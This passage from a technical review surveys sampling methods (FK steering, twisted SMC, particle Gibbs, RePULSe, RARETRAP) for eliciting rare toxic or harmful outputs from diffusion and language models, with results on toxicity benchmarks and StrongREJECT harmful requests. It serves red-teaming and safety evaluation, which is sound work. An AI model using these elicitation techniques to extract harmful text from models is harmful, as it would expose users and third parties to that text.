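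*TINA+* (2026) describes a further problem with interpreting such findings. The method starts from a picture of the erased concept and optimises to find starting noise from which the erased model will generate it. With a simple version of this search, even a random diffusion model can seem to generate the concept, so finding a trajectory does not prove that the erased model has kept any knowledge. *TINA+* therefore restricts the search to trajectories consistent with the diffusion process. Particle search with the unmodified sampler has less of this problem because the model itself generates every step, but a control model that never learned the concept would still be a useful check.

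### Reversing the reward to reduce harm

A tester can also reverse the reward so that the same samplers search for safe outputs. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-8 and eight-particle FK steering this way, as baselines for its safety method, SADDER. The samplers were run on LLaDA and Dream, masked text diffusion models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as MDLM. The prompts, 600 each from RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails, were selected because they tend to lead to unsafe continuations. A RoBERTa classifier supplied the reward, and Llama Guard 3 classified the finished texts. The table shows the share classified as unsafe, with 95% confidence intervals.

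| Model and prompts | Unmodified | Best-of-8 | FK steering, 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | 38.6% | 19.0% (16.7–21.5) | 20.6% (18.1–23.0) |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 38.6% | 18.6% (16.3–20.9) | 28.2% (25.4–30.9) |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | 46.8% | 24.6% (22.0–27.3) | 25.1% (22.5–27.7) |
| Dream, BeaverTails | 38.7% | 20.0% (17.8–22.2) | 27.8% (25.2–30.4) |

Both samplers reduced harm, but particle search did only about as well as best-of-8 on RealToxicityPrompts and clearly worse on BeaverTails. This fits the pattern in the image results, because more than half of LLaDA's ordinary continuations were already safe. Eight independent draws would therefore usually include several safe ones. Restricting a model to outputs that make up 61% of its distribution takes a KL divergence of only about 0.5 nats, compared with 5.8 for a behaviour that occurs 0.3% of the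 time.

When good outputs are common, resampling can even make the search worse, because it replaces independent candidates with similar ones. Yusuf and colleagues also scored each particle on a single sampled completion, so the search may often have dropped the wrong particles. They did not test these explanations separately.

Neither sampler came close to eliminating unsafe text. If each LLaDA continuation had an independent 38.6% chance of being unsafe and the reward always identified a safe one when there was one, best-of-8 would return unsafe text 0.05% of the time. The measured rate was 19%. Some prompts probably lead to unsafe text on almost every draw, and the toxicity classifier and Llama Guard surely classify some texts differently.

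Both methods needed 256 runs of the diffusion model per text, not counting classifier calls, while ordinary sampling needed 32. SADDER changes the model's word predictions at positions where its internal representations resemble those of harmful texts, and needs only the usual 32 runs. On LLaDA and RealToxicityPrompts, it reduced the unsafe rate to 29.4%, similar to the 30.6% that best-of-2 achieved with 64 runs. But it doubled the perplexity of the continuations from 21 to 42, while best-of-2 left it unchanged.

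Yusuf and colleagues also tried best-of-n on two text diffusion models, Duo and UDLM, that can revise any token at any step. On Duo, best-of-8 gave the lowest unsafe rate of any method, 33.1%. On UDLM, ordinary sampling produced unsafe text 68.5% of the time, and best-of-n with three, five or eight draws did not improve on that rate.

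## Search in ordinary language models

The particle searches described so far ran on diffusion models, which produce a rough draft of the whole output at every step for the tester to score. Most deployed language models write from left to right, so partway through, the tester can score only the beginning of the text.

A tester can still run the classifier on the unfinished text, but a low score is a poor predictor of how the text will end. Liu and colleagues point out that the score mainly reflects how toxic the text already is, while the search needs an estimate of how likely it is to become toxic. A story that so far reads only "You are" scores as harmless whether a compliment or an insult comes next.

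Liu and colleagues measured the effect on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They used a story opening that leads to a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 ordinary samples. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, stops every few tokens, sorts the partial texts into groups, and resamples so that each group has about the same number of texts. When they grouped the texts by classifier score alone, 97% of the finished texts were toxic, but the estimated probability of a toxic text varied more between runs than it would have with ordinary sampling. Most of the toxic texts probably descended from a few partial texts that had turned toxic early. Grouping by the model's internal representations up to the eighth stop, and by classifier score after that, cut the estimate's standard deviation by more than half.

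The MDLM searches scored several completions of each partial text. Doing this with an autoregressive model takes much more computation, because the model must run once for every token. For a 50-token text, generating four completions after each token would add about 4,900 tokens per particle, and if the behaviour is rare, nearly all of the completions would be harmless. Much of the work on ordinary language models therefore trains a network to predict how a partial text will turn out.

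### The optimal twist function

The ideal prediction is the optimal twist function, the expected exponentiated reward given the text so far:

$$\psi_t^*(x_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda\,r(x_{1:T}))\,\big|\,x_{1:t}\big].$$

The average runs over all the ways in which the unmodified model might finish the text. (Nested SMC uses the same quantity for diffusion models.) To see why it is ideal, add up the tilted probabilities of all the texts that begin with $x_{1:t}$:

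$$p_\lambda(x_{1:t})=\frac1Z\sum_{x_{t+1:T}}p(x_{1:T})\exp(\lambda\,r(x_{1:T}))=\frac{p(x_{1:t})\,\psi_t^*(x_{1:t})}{Z}.$$

Dividing this by the same expression for one token fewer gives the ideal distribution for the next token:

$$p_\lambda(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})=p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\frac{\psi_t^*(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}^*(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The denominator is the average of the numerator over the model's possible next tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. A sampler that used these probabilities at every step would draw exactly from the tilted distribution, with a single particle and no resampling.

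Suppose a model writes only two tokens. The first is "The" (90%) or "You" (10%), and the second is either an insult or a harmless word. An insult follows "The" 0.1% of the time and "You" 2% of the time. Let the reward be 1 for an insult and 0 otherwise, with $\lambda=\log 1{,}000\approx6.9$, so that $\exp(\lambda r)$ is 1,000 or 1. The twists are then

$$\psi^*(\text{The})=0.999\times1+0.001\times1{,}000=1.999,$$
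$$\psi^*(\text{You})=0.98\times1+0.02\times1{,}000=20.98.$$

Before the first token, the twist is $0.9\times1.999+0.1\times20.98\approx3.897$. The ideal probability of "You" is therefore $0.1\times20.98/3.897$, or 53.8%.

| Event | Model | Ideal sampler |
|---|---|---|
| First token is "The" | 90% | 46.2% |
| First token is "You" | 10% | 53.8% |
| Insult after "The" | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Insult after "You" | 2% | 95.3% |
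| Insult overall | 0.29% | 74.4% |

A toxicity classifier would hardly distinguish between "You" and "The" as first tokens, although an insult is 20 times as likely after "You". "The" is so common that 31% of the model's insults still begin with it, and the ideal sampler preserves that share. A search that always took the token with the highest twist would start every text with "You" and never find the insults that begin with other words.

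The optimal twist is infeasible to compute for real text. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2 Small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token continuations. They also note that if the reward only marks whether the behaviour occurs, the optimal twist's value before the first token is the elicitation probability itself. Computing that value would already measure how rare the behaviour is.

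### Twisted SMC

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to approximate the optimal twists and use it to guide a particle search. Twisted SMC already existed in statistics, and they contributed a way to learn the twists for a language model when the reward is available only at the end of the text.

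If a proposal $q$ picks the next token, each particle's weight is multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}\times\frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The actual $\exp(\lambda r)$ replaces the learned twist at the last token. The intermediate twists then cancel, as the intermediate rewards do in FK steering's difference potential. Even a badly trained network therefore leads to the right distribution if there are enough particles.

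The twists can also be used only as weights. The unmodified model then picks each token, the first fraction equals 1, and resampling copies the particles whose twist values have risen. In the two-token example, however, eight particles would all start with "The" 43% of the time, leaving no particle that starts with "You" to copy.

When the twists are used as proposals, they change the choice of token directly, because the sampler draws each token from $q$, which is proportional to $p\,\psi_t$. Zhao and colleagues designed the network so that the sampler can apply this adjustment to the whole vocabulary at each step. With perfect twists, each particle would have a 54% chance of drawing "You", and all the weights would be equal. For the last token, the sampler uses a learned approximation of the reward, because calculating the true reward would take a separate classifier run for every token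 in the vocabulary. The final weight corrects the approximation's error.

### Contrastive twist learning

To train the network, Zhao and colleagues compare two kinds of partial text. Positive examples come from the target distribution, and negative examples come from the distribution that the current twists imply. The training step for texts of length $t$ follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\nabla\log\psi_t(x_{1:t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{current twists}}\big[\nabla\log\psi_t(x_{1:t})\big].$$

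This raises the twist for openings that are more common in the target than under the current twists, and lowers it for those that are less common. In the two-token example, an untrained network that gives every text the same twist would start 10% of texts with "You", compared with 54% in the target. Training would raise the twist for "You" until the two percentages matched.

The update reduces the forward KL divergence, which measures coverage. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction because an opening that looks unpromising may still lead to a high reward, and the search can't recover an opening it has dropped.

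The positive examples are the hard ones to get. If the behaviour is common enough, the tester can sample from the model and keep the texts that show it. Otherwise, the method generates texts with the current twists and weights them by their actual rewards. Each finished text provides an example for every length, since the tester can cut it off after any token.

### Two-sided bounds on accuracy

Twisted SMC can also be used to check how close its samples are to the target. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of $Z$, the constant that normalises the tilted distribution. The estimate is correct on average, but the average of its logarithm is a lower bound on $\log Z$, because a logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an equally large overestimate.

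Zhao and colleagues get an upper bound by planting one exact sample from the target among the particles and keeping a copy of it through every resampling, much like the reference in particle Gibbs. The logarithm of the estimate is then too high on average. The gap between the two bounds is at least the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the target and the distribution of texts picked from the search according to their weights, so if the bounds are 0.2 nats apart, the two divergences add up to at most 0.2 nats.

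The upper bound requires at least one real hit from the target, so the check is hardest to run on the rarest behaviours, where a tester has the most reason to doubt the samples.

### Results on toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". Their first target contained only stories that a toxicity classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

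Importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found no such story. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds close together, but it needed many particles. Using the twists as proposals needed orders of magnitude fewer particles to do the same. Resampling then made no noticeable difference, because the network had learned the task well enough to leave little for the particle search to correct.

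The second target weights each story by the classifier's probability of "toxic", which gives the tilted distribution at $\lambda=1$ with the log-probability as reward. The table shows how far single samples from each method were from this target, in nats. The methods in the first four rows learn twists, and those in the last two fine-tune a copy of the model.

| Method | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
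|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Twists from soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Twists from SIXO (target or model?) | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| Twists from FUDGE (will it be toxic?) | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

SIXO trains the network to distinguish the target's partial texts from the model's, and FUDGE trains it to predict the final label. Contrastive learning was the best of the twist methods, but DPG, which minimises the forward divergence, did about as well. PPO had the lowest reverse divergence and a higher forward divergence, as expected, because it minimises the reverse divergence in training. A forward divergence of 1.07 nats means that the sampler typically gives a story from the target about a third of the probability it should have.

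At $\lambda=10$, the strength used in the FK steering experiments on toxicity, Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples and could only show an example. They also tested a somewhat larger model, GPT-2 Medium, on one-star product reviews, where contrastive twists did best in both directions (0.55 and 0.47 nats). More recently, Xun and colleagues found that contrastive twist learning did not beat plain fine-tuning on hits when the only training signal was yes or no.

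### Twisted SMC on an 8-billion-parameter model

Liu and colleagues compared twisted SMC with their weighted ensemble method on small and larger models. On TinyStories-33M with the toxic story opening, 44.7% of twisted SMC's samples were toxic, compared with 0.001% of ordinary samples. One twisted SMC run in eight found no toxic samples, while about 84% of ordinary sampling runs would find none with the same budget of 14,336 samples.

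The advantage disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open chat model with 8 billion parameters. Here the prompts were harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and each method had 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the share of samples that the benchmark's evaluator counted as hits.

| Type of request | Ordinary sampling | Twisted SMC | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.56% | 2.90% |
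| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.17% | 2.33% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.61% |

Twisted SMC found fewer hits than ordinary sampling in all three categories. A likely reason is the small number of samples, since 1,024 ordinary replies to the request about illegal goods would contain only two or three hits to learn from. The exact rates are uncertain after five runs, but the results don't support assuming that the success on children's stories carries over to larger models. The weighted ensemble needs no training, but it clearly beat ordinary sampling only in the rarest category.

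### Learning from progressively higher scores

Adaptive multilevel twisted SMC, which Zixuan Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, addresses the shortage of hits. According to Xun and colleagues, the method trains contrastive twists on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. As in splitting, each stage makes texts above one threshold common enough that some pass the next.

The stages only work if the scores distinguish between texts that fall short of the target. A toxicity classifier can do this, for example by rating a rude remark above a polite one. But Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of practical interest are binary: an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. They left the method out of their benchmark because it needs continuous scores and the benchmark provides only yes-or-no labels. A tester could ask a judge to grade near misses, but the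 judge might give high grades to texts that resemble the behaviour without ever leading to it.

Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model, using a differentiable stand-in for the behaviour that provides a training signal even before any sample shows the behaviour itself. They tested this on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), with events as rare as one in a billion. The stand-in again has to suit the behaviour.

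### RePULSe: finding bad outputs in order to train them away

A learned sampler can also supply training data for making a model safer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs and training lowers the probability of the bad ones. As the model improves, it generates fewer bad outputs, so training has fewer chances to correct those that remain. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, call their remedy RePULSe. It repeats the following cycle:

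1. Sample outputs from the model and apply an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
2. Sample other outputs from a second, learned model that specialises in low-reward text.
3. Weight these by how well they fit a tilted distribution that favours low reward, and lower their probability under the main model.
4. Update the second model with a variant of contrastive twist learning, so that it keeps up with the main model's changes.

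The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a small, older model, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens. These continuations were short enough for the researchers to calculate the exact total probability of any word on a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower probability, with nearly the same average reward.

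The more realistic tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with replies of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with replies of up to 100. Both models were trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. RePULSe generates about twice as many samples per update, so it made half as many updates to the main model to keep the comparison fair. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low-reward replies, although on the smaller model the improvement appeared only among settings where such replies were already infrequent. Fewer adversarial attacks also seemed to succeed, but that test covered only ten prompts.

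These gains depended on training the models nearly to convergence, and a strong penalty for moving away from the original model made that practical. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell well behind baselines that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model with very few bad outputs at the start may give the second model little to learn from. Well-trained commercial models produce very few bad outputs, and no results exist yet for a model of that size. The second model is itself hazardous because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

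### Markov chain sampling of rare outputs

Dorman and colleagues avoid learned twists by repeatedly editing one complete text. Their method comes from transition path sampling, which chemists and physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. At each step, they cut the text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and then choose whether to keep the new version or the old one.

For texts of fixed length, the rule for accepting a new version is simple. Suppose both versions share the opening $h$ and have endings $a$ (old) and $b$ (new). The model proposes $b$ with probability $p(b\mid h)$ and would propose the reverse change with probability $p(a\mid h)$. These cancel the model probabilities in the tilted distribution, leaving

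$$P(\text{accept})=\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big(\lambda\,[r(h,b)-r(h,a)]\big)\Big\}.$$

The chain always accepts a change that raises the reward and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. At $\lambda=10$, it accepts a drop of 0.1 in the reward 37% of the time. Over many steps, the texts it visits follow the tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues raised the steering strength in ten stages, so that each stage started close to its target.

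The token probabilities cancel, so this version needs only the completions. The interface must still let the tester supply the start of a reply for the model to continue, which chat services do not always allow.

The experiments used 100-token completions from TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters. The main reward was a readability formula, and hard-to-read text stood in for unwanted behaviour because the model is supposed to write for children. When both methods generated about 400 million tokens, the chains reached scores far beyond those from ordinary sampling. Many of the extreme texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability.

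The method has trouble with behaviours that depend on a text's opening, because changing an early word means rewriting everything after it, and the new ending usually has a lower reward. Yang and colleagues tested it on events whose probabilities they had established independently, and it produced no hits for events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to its reliance on local changes, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of texts. Dorman and colleagues say that behaviours with a reward of zero almost everywhere need a smoother substitute reward, so this method also needs a signal to guide it before the first hit.

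### Training costs and access to the model

A twist function applies to one reward, so a tester who moves from insults to dangerous medical advice has to train a new one. A network trained on a single prompt may also not work for others. Zhao and colleagues trained one shared network for a different task, filling in 15 missing tokens before a given continuation. Its forward and reverse divergences were 8.9 and 23.9 nats, compared with about 1 for toxic stories. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but sharing a network does not guarantee accurate samples.

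These methods are also limited by how much access the tester has to the model. To use twists as proposals, the tester has to adjust the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, and closed models do not expose the full distribution. The weighted ensemble avoids this, but its better version needs access to the model's internal representations. Using twists only as weights would work with text alone if a separate network supplied them and the interface could continue partial replies, but it would need many more particles.

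In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for extreme replies using only a model's prompts and replies. Their method, RARETRAP, uses a second, open model to turn random vectors into prompts, then resamples and modifies the vectors that led to the most extreme replies. They applied it to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and induced excessively long replies with as few as 200 queries. Length suits this approach because every reply has a length, so the search can rank ordinary replies from the start. But RARETRAP searches over prompts and makes the model choose its most likely token at each step, so it cannot find a harmful reply that the same prompt would produce only once in a million runs.

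## Fluency, realism and the strength of elicitation

A search that returns toxic text in most of its runs proves that the model can produce such text, but not that the text resembles what users would eventually see. Experimenters usually report perplexity to address this concern, but it does so only partly.

### Three properties that can come apart

The first property is fluency, meaning that the text reads well. The usual measure is low perplexity under an outside model such as GPT-2 XL. The second is realism, meaning that the tested model gives the text a fairly high probability compared with other texts that show the behaviour. The comparison is relative because every rare harmful output is improbable in absolute terms. The third is coverage, meaning that a set of outputs includes most of the ways the model tends to fail.

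A harmless task from the benchmark by Xun and colleagues illustrates the difference between fluency and realism. The prompt asks a small chat model for major social networking tools, and the target behaviour is any mention of ChatGPT, which occurs in about one reply in 20,000. In the genuine example they print, the model sorts the tools into categories and lists ChatGPT under the first, AI tools. When a system prompt told the model to mention ChatGPT, one reply began by saying that ChatGPT was "developed by Google DeepMind". The sentence is fluent, but the model would hardly ever write it without the system prompt. The reverse KL divergence for this method was 25.6 nats, which means that a typical hit was over 100 billion times as likely under this method as among the model's genuine hits.

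Text can be realistic, in the sense of being typical of a model's output, without being fluent. In tests by Singhal and colleagues, a grammar classifier rated only 29% of ordinary MDLM samples acceptable.

A set of realistic texts can have poor coverage. On the ChatGPT task, contrastive twist learning had a reverse divergence of only 3.9 nats but a forward divergence of 23.7. Its hits were much more like the model's own, but it gave very little probability to many replies in which the model mentions ChatGPT.

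### Reward minus divergence

The tilted distribution addresses the second property directly. For a sampler $q$ and a tested model $p$, it is the distribution that maximises

$$J(q)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term favours high-reward outputs, and the second charges for moving away from the model. (Dang and colleagues put the weight on the KL term instead and call it $\beta$, so their $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to $\lambda=10$.)

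To see why the tilted distribution is the optimum, take the logarithm of its definition, which gives $\lambda r(x)=\log p_\lambda(x)-\log p(x)+\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective, the terms in $\log p$ cancel and leave

$$J(q)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q=p_\lambda$. Any other sampler falls short of the best possible value by exactly its reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution.

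The toy model from the first section, with its polite sentence, sharp remark and open abuse, gives an idea of the exchange rate:

| Distribution | Average classifier score | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.007 | 0 |
| Tilted, $\lambda=1$ | 0.47 | 3.5 nats |
| Behaviour posterior | 0.55 | 4.6 nats |
| Tilted, $\lambda=10$ | 0.89 | 7.7 nats |

Moving from the behaviour posterior to $\lambda=10$ raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.89, with a penalty of about 3 nats. All the outputs in both distributions count as toxic, so the change doesn't help a tester who wants typical failures.

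The objective only weakly penalizes poor coverage. Suppose a sampler at $\lambda=10$ returns only open abuse and never a sharp remark. It misses 22% of the tilted distribution and almost all of the model's real failures, but its objective is only 0.24 nats below the maximum. The objective also has no term for fluency, so if the tested model writes badly, samples from the tilted distribution will be badly written too.

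### Reading the perplexities

On SSD-LM, guidance reduces fluency much more than resampling does. Ordinary samples had a perplexity of 23.2 under GPT-2 XL. Guidance raised this to 40.3, or 43.3 with learned gradients, while resampling with eight particles raised it only to 23.9, or 26.9 with learned rewards. Resampling is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants readable toxic text from SSD-LM, even though a single guided trajectory produces about as much toxic text.

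These figures average over all the returned texts, including the harmless ones, so the toxic texts may be less fluent than the averages suggest. With eight plain particles, a quarter of the texts were toxic. If the rest kept the usual perplexity of 23.2, the toxic ones would average about 26. The same calculation for learned rewards, where 39% of the texts were toxic, gives about 33.

Alternatively, insults may be harder for GPT-2 XL to predict than ordinary prose. The fair baseline would be the perplexity of the toxic texts that SSD-LM generates without steering, but 900 unsteered samples contain only about four.

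MDLM's perplexity started at 85.3, and searching with eight particles lowered it to 74.3, or to 82.9 with better scoring. The search therefore didn't make the text worse, but these results can't show that it found fluent toxic text, because MDLM's text was poor to begin with. GPT-2 Medium, an autoregressive model about twice MDLM's size, had a perplexity of 14.1 on the same prompts, and the grammar classifier accepted 88% of its texts.

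Part of the gap between the three models comes from how the experimenters sampled from them. They restricted SSD-LM to the most likely words, which keeps its perplexity low, so the perplexities of 23.2 and 85.3 aren't a fair comparison of the two models' quality.

Singhal and colleagues report no probabilities under SSD-LM or MDLM for the toxic texts. Their perplexities measure fluency, and realism remains unmeasured.

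### Why resampling the model's own steps keeps text fluent

Suppose the model gives an ill-fitting word a 1 in 10,000 chance at the next step. With eight particles, the chance that at least one samples the word is at most 8 in 10,000, however highly the classifier would score it, because resampling can copy a particle only after the model has written it.

Guidance has no such limit. In the discrete form described earlier, it multiplies each word's probability by $\exp(\lambda g)$, where $g$ is the estimated gain in reward. At $\lambda=10$, an estimated gain of 0.7 multiplies the word's weight by about 1,100 and raises its chance to roughly 10%. If the estimate is wrong, the sampler will insert a word that neither fits the sentence nor makes it toxic. In SSD-LM, guidance also acts on every position at every step, so errors can accumulate.

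Correction weights can undo some of this damage by penalising trajectories that only the guidance made likely. Outputs sampled with four particles and learned gradients had a perplexity of 36.0, against 43.3 for learned guidance alone, and were toxic more often.

A similar argument applies to perfect sampling from the behaviour posterior. For any kind of defect, such as garbled grammar,

$$P(\text{garbled}\mid\text{toxic})\le\frac{P(\text{garbled})}{P(\text{toxic})}.$$

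If the model garbles one text in 100,000 and writes a toxic one 0.3% of the time, at most 0.33% of its toxic texts can be garbled. This bound weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, it rises to 1,000%, so every hit could be garbled. Some of the genuine rare hits that Xun and colleagues print are muddled, including one that explains the idiom "get sandbagged" as being run over or destroyed.

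Fluent steps don't guarantee a realistic text. If selection doubles the chance of the surviving continuation in each of 50 rounds, the search is $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely to produce the finished text as ordinary sampling from the model. Each step would still look natural, and the text might not score as unusual under GPT-2 XL.

### Repetitive text and low perplexity

Perplexity can also fall for a bad reason. Language models are good at predicting that a repeated phrase will repeat again. Suppose a text has ten different tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, and then repeats them four times with a probability of 0.9 per token. The first ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 100. For the full text of 50 tokens it is

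$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{10\times4.605+40\times0.105}{50}\Big)\approx2.7.$$

No reader would call this text fluent. Text can also be likely under the tested model's own probabilities without being fluent. For example, TinyStories-8M assigned high probability to chains of one repeated syllable.

A simple check is to measure the share of words, word pairs and word triples in the outputs that are distinct. In the example above, only about 20% of the words and word pairs are distinct.

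A separate experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows why the check matters. They steered SSD-LM towards low perplexity, using the smaller GPT-2 as the reward and four particles. The perplexity under GPT-2 XL fell from 23.2 to 11.0, lower than GPT-2 Medium's 14.1. But the share of distinct word pairs also fell, from 83% to 73%. The share of texts that the grammar classifier accepted rose from 68% to 80%, still below GPT-2 Medium's 88%, so the grammar improved by less than the perplexity alone would suggest.

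Repetition doesn't seem to explain the low perplexities in the toxicity runs. With eight particles, the share of distinct word pairs fell only slightly, from 83% to 81% for SSD-LM and from 91% to 89% for MDLM. Guidance raised SSD-LM's share to 89%, but perplexity was also much higher, so the added variety probably came from words that didn't fit.

### More particles, more passes and corrected guidance

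Particle Gibbs offers a choice between adding particles and rerunning the search around a stored trajectory. Dang and colleagues found that adding particles raised the toxicity rate but clearly worsened perplexity, while adding passes raised toxicity and left perplexity roughly unchanged. (They plot these results without giving numbers, and one sentence of the discussion says "higher $k$", the number of particles, where it must mean more passes.)

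They call the higher perplexity a sign of reward hacking, in which the search exploits flaws in the reward. It may be, but more particles also bring the search closer to the tilted distribution, which at $\lambda=10$ may itself contain less predictable text. One would have to read the texts or score them with a second classifier to tell these explanations apart.

Additional passes also need enough particles to work with. The table shows toxicity rates for different ways of dividing the same number of trajectories:

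| Trajectories in total | One pass | Two passes | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81.3% | 73.7% | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| 64 | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 256 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

With 16 trajectories, eight passes leave only two particles per pass, and one of those is the stored reference. With 64 or more trajectories, the rates are so close to 100% that the main reason to use extra passes is lower perplexity.

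On MDLM, with a budget of 16 units, where generating a text and scoring an unfinished one each count as one unit, a single pass of particle Gibbs reached 91% and FK steering at most 40%. But Dang and colleagues ran particle Gibbs with a sampler that can mask words again and resampled every 5 steps, while FK steering used the standard sampler and resampled every 20. On LLaDA, where both methods used the same sampler and schedule, particle Gibbs reached 48% and FK steering 43%. Most of the gain on MDLM therefore probably came from the better sampler or the more frequent resampling.

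Lee and colleagues measure the trade-off in corrected guidance. The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, an outside scoring service. The perplexities come from a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on data in the style of the task, so they aren't comparable with those for SSD-LM and MDLM. All the corrected runs in the table used a guidance strength of 1.

| Method | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
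|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.13 | 44 |
| Guidance, strength 1 | 0.46 | 67 |
| Guidance, strength 1.2 | 0.51 | 71 |
| Corrected, $\lambda=1$ | 0.45 | 67 |
| Corrected, $\lambda=2$ | 0.58 | 62 |
| Corrected, $\lambda=4$ | 0.60 | 89 |
| Corrected, $\lambda=8$ | 0.56 | 77 |

At $\lambda=1$, where guidance needs no correction in theory, the correction changed almost nothing. At $\lambda=2$, it raised toxicity considerably without visibly reducing fluency. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 increased toxicity by only 0.02 but increased perplexity from 62 to 89. At $\lambda=8$, toxicity was slightly lower, perhaps because 50 particles are too few for such a steep target. The standard deviations of the perplexities range from about 4 to 13, so the exact ordering is uncertain, but the best compromise between toxicity and fluency in this test was at a $\lambda$ well below the 10 used in the FK steering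 experiments.

On sentiment, the correction at $\lambda=2$ raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.2% with the perplexity unchanged at about 80. (The results at $\lambda=8$ are less reliable. The table gives exactly the same perplexities and standard deviations there as for plain guidance, which looks like a copying error.)

### Image diversity and steering strength

The clearest measurements of lost variety come from images. The next table gives CLIP diversity and ImageReward scores for sets of four images from Singhal and colleagues.

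| Model and method | Diversity | Average reward | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.4**, independent | 0.348 | 0.234 | 0.800 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.173 | 0.502 | 0.763 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 0.091 | 0.811 | 0.927 |
| **Stable Diffusion 2.1**, independent | 0.318 | 0.372 | 0.888 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.164 | 0.579 | 0.826 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 0.087 | 0.891 | 1.006 |

At $\lambda=10$, diversity fell by nearly three quarters. In return, the average image scored about as well as the best of four independent ones.

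At $\lambda=1$, diversity fell by half and the average reward rose, but the best image in each set scored slightly lower than the best of four independent images. Such mild steering is therefore worse than best-of-4 for a tester who keeps only the top output, because four similar images give fewer chances of an unusually high-scoring one.

The diversity of 0.22 at $\lambda=2$, given earlier for Stable Diffusion 1.4, is higher than the 0.173 at $\lambda=1$ here. The runs at $\lambda=2$ used a different set of prompts, so the two sets of results do not form a single curve.

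With text, keeping only one output per run avoids this loss, but a high steering strength can still narrow the final collection because every run targets the same tilted distribution. For example, twenty runs may produce twenty differently worded open insults but no sharp remarks.

A search can also lose variety that its target distribution contains. Lee and colleagues searched for images of the digit 4 with 16 particles and got 16 identical pictures. When they resampled only half of the particles at a time, the images differed, and a digit classifier recognised more of them correctly. The tilted distribution contained many different 4s, so the identical pictures were a failure of the search.

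### Overfitting to the classifier

In the best MDLM setting, the steering classifier, which supplied the reward, labelled 64.7% of the returned texts toxic, while the holdout classifier labelled 51.7% toxic. So at least 13% of all the returned texts, or a fifth of the apparent successes, were toxic only according to the steering classifier. We would expect this gap if the search were overfitting to that classifier's quirks.

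The holdout rate is usually higher than the steering rate. It was lower in only three settings, all with eight particles, and only one of those was on SSD-LM.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because the holdout classifier also labels more of the ordinary samples toxic. A classifier this lenient can give a higher toxicity rate even when some of the texts are exploiting the first classifier. Its leniency also makes the 13-point drop on MDLM more suspicious.

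Comparing the classifiers text by text would be better. A tester could measure how many of the texts that the steering classifier flagged without any search are confirmed by the holdout classifier, then do the same for the texts that the search found. A lower confirmation rate for the search's texts would be direct evidence of overfitting. Human review would be a stronger check, and a random sample of 100 of the search's texts would be enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within about 10 percentage points.

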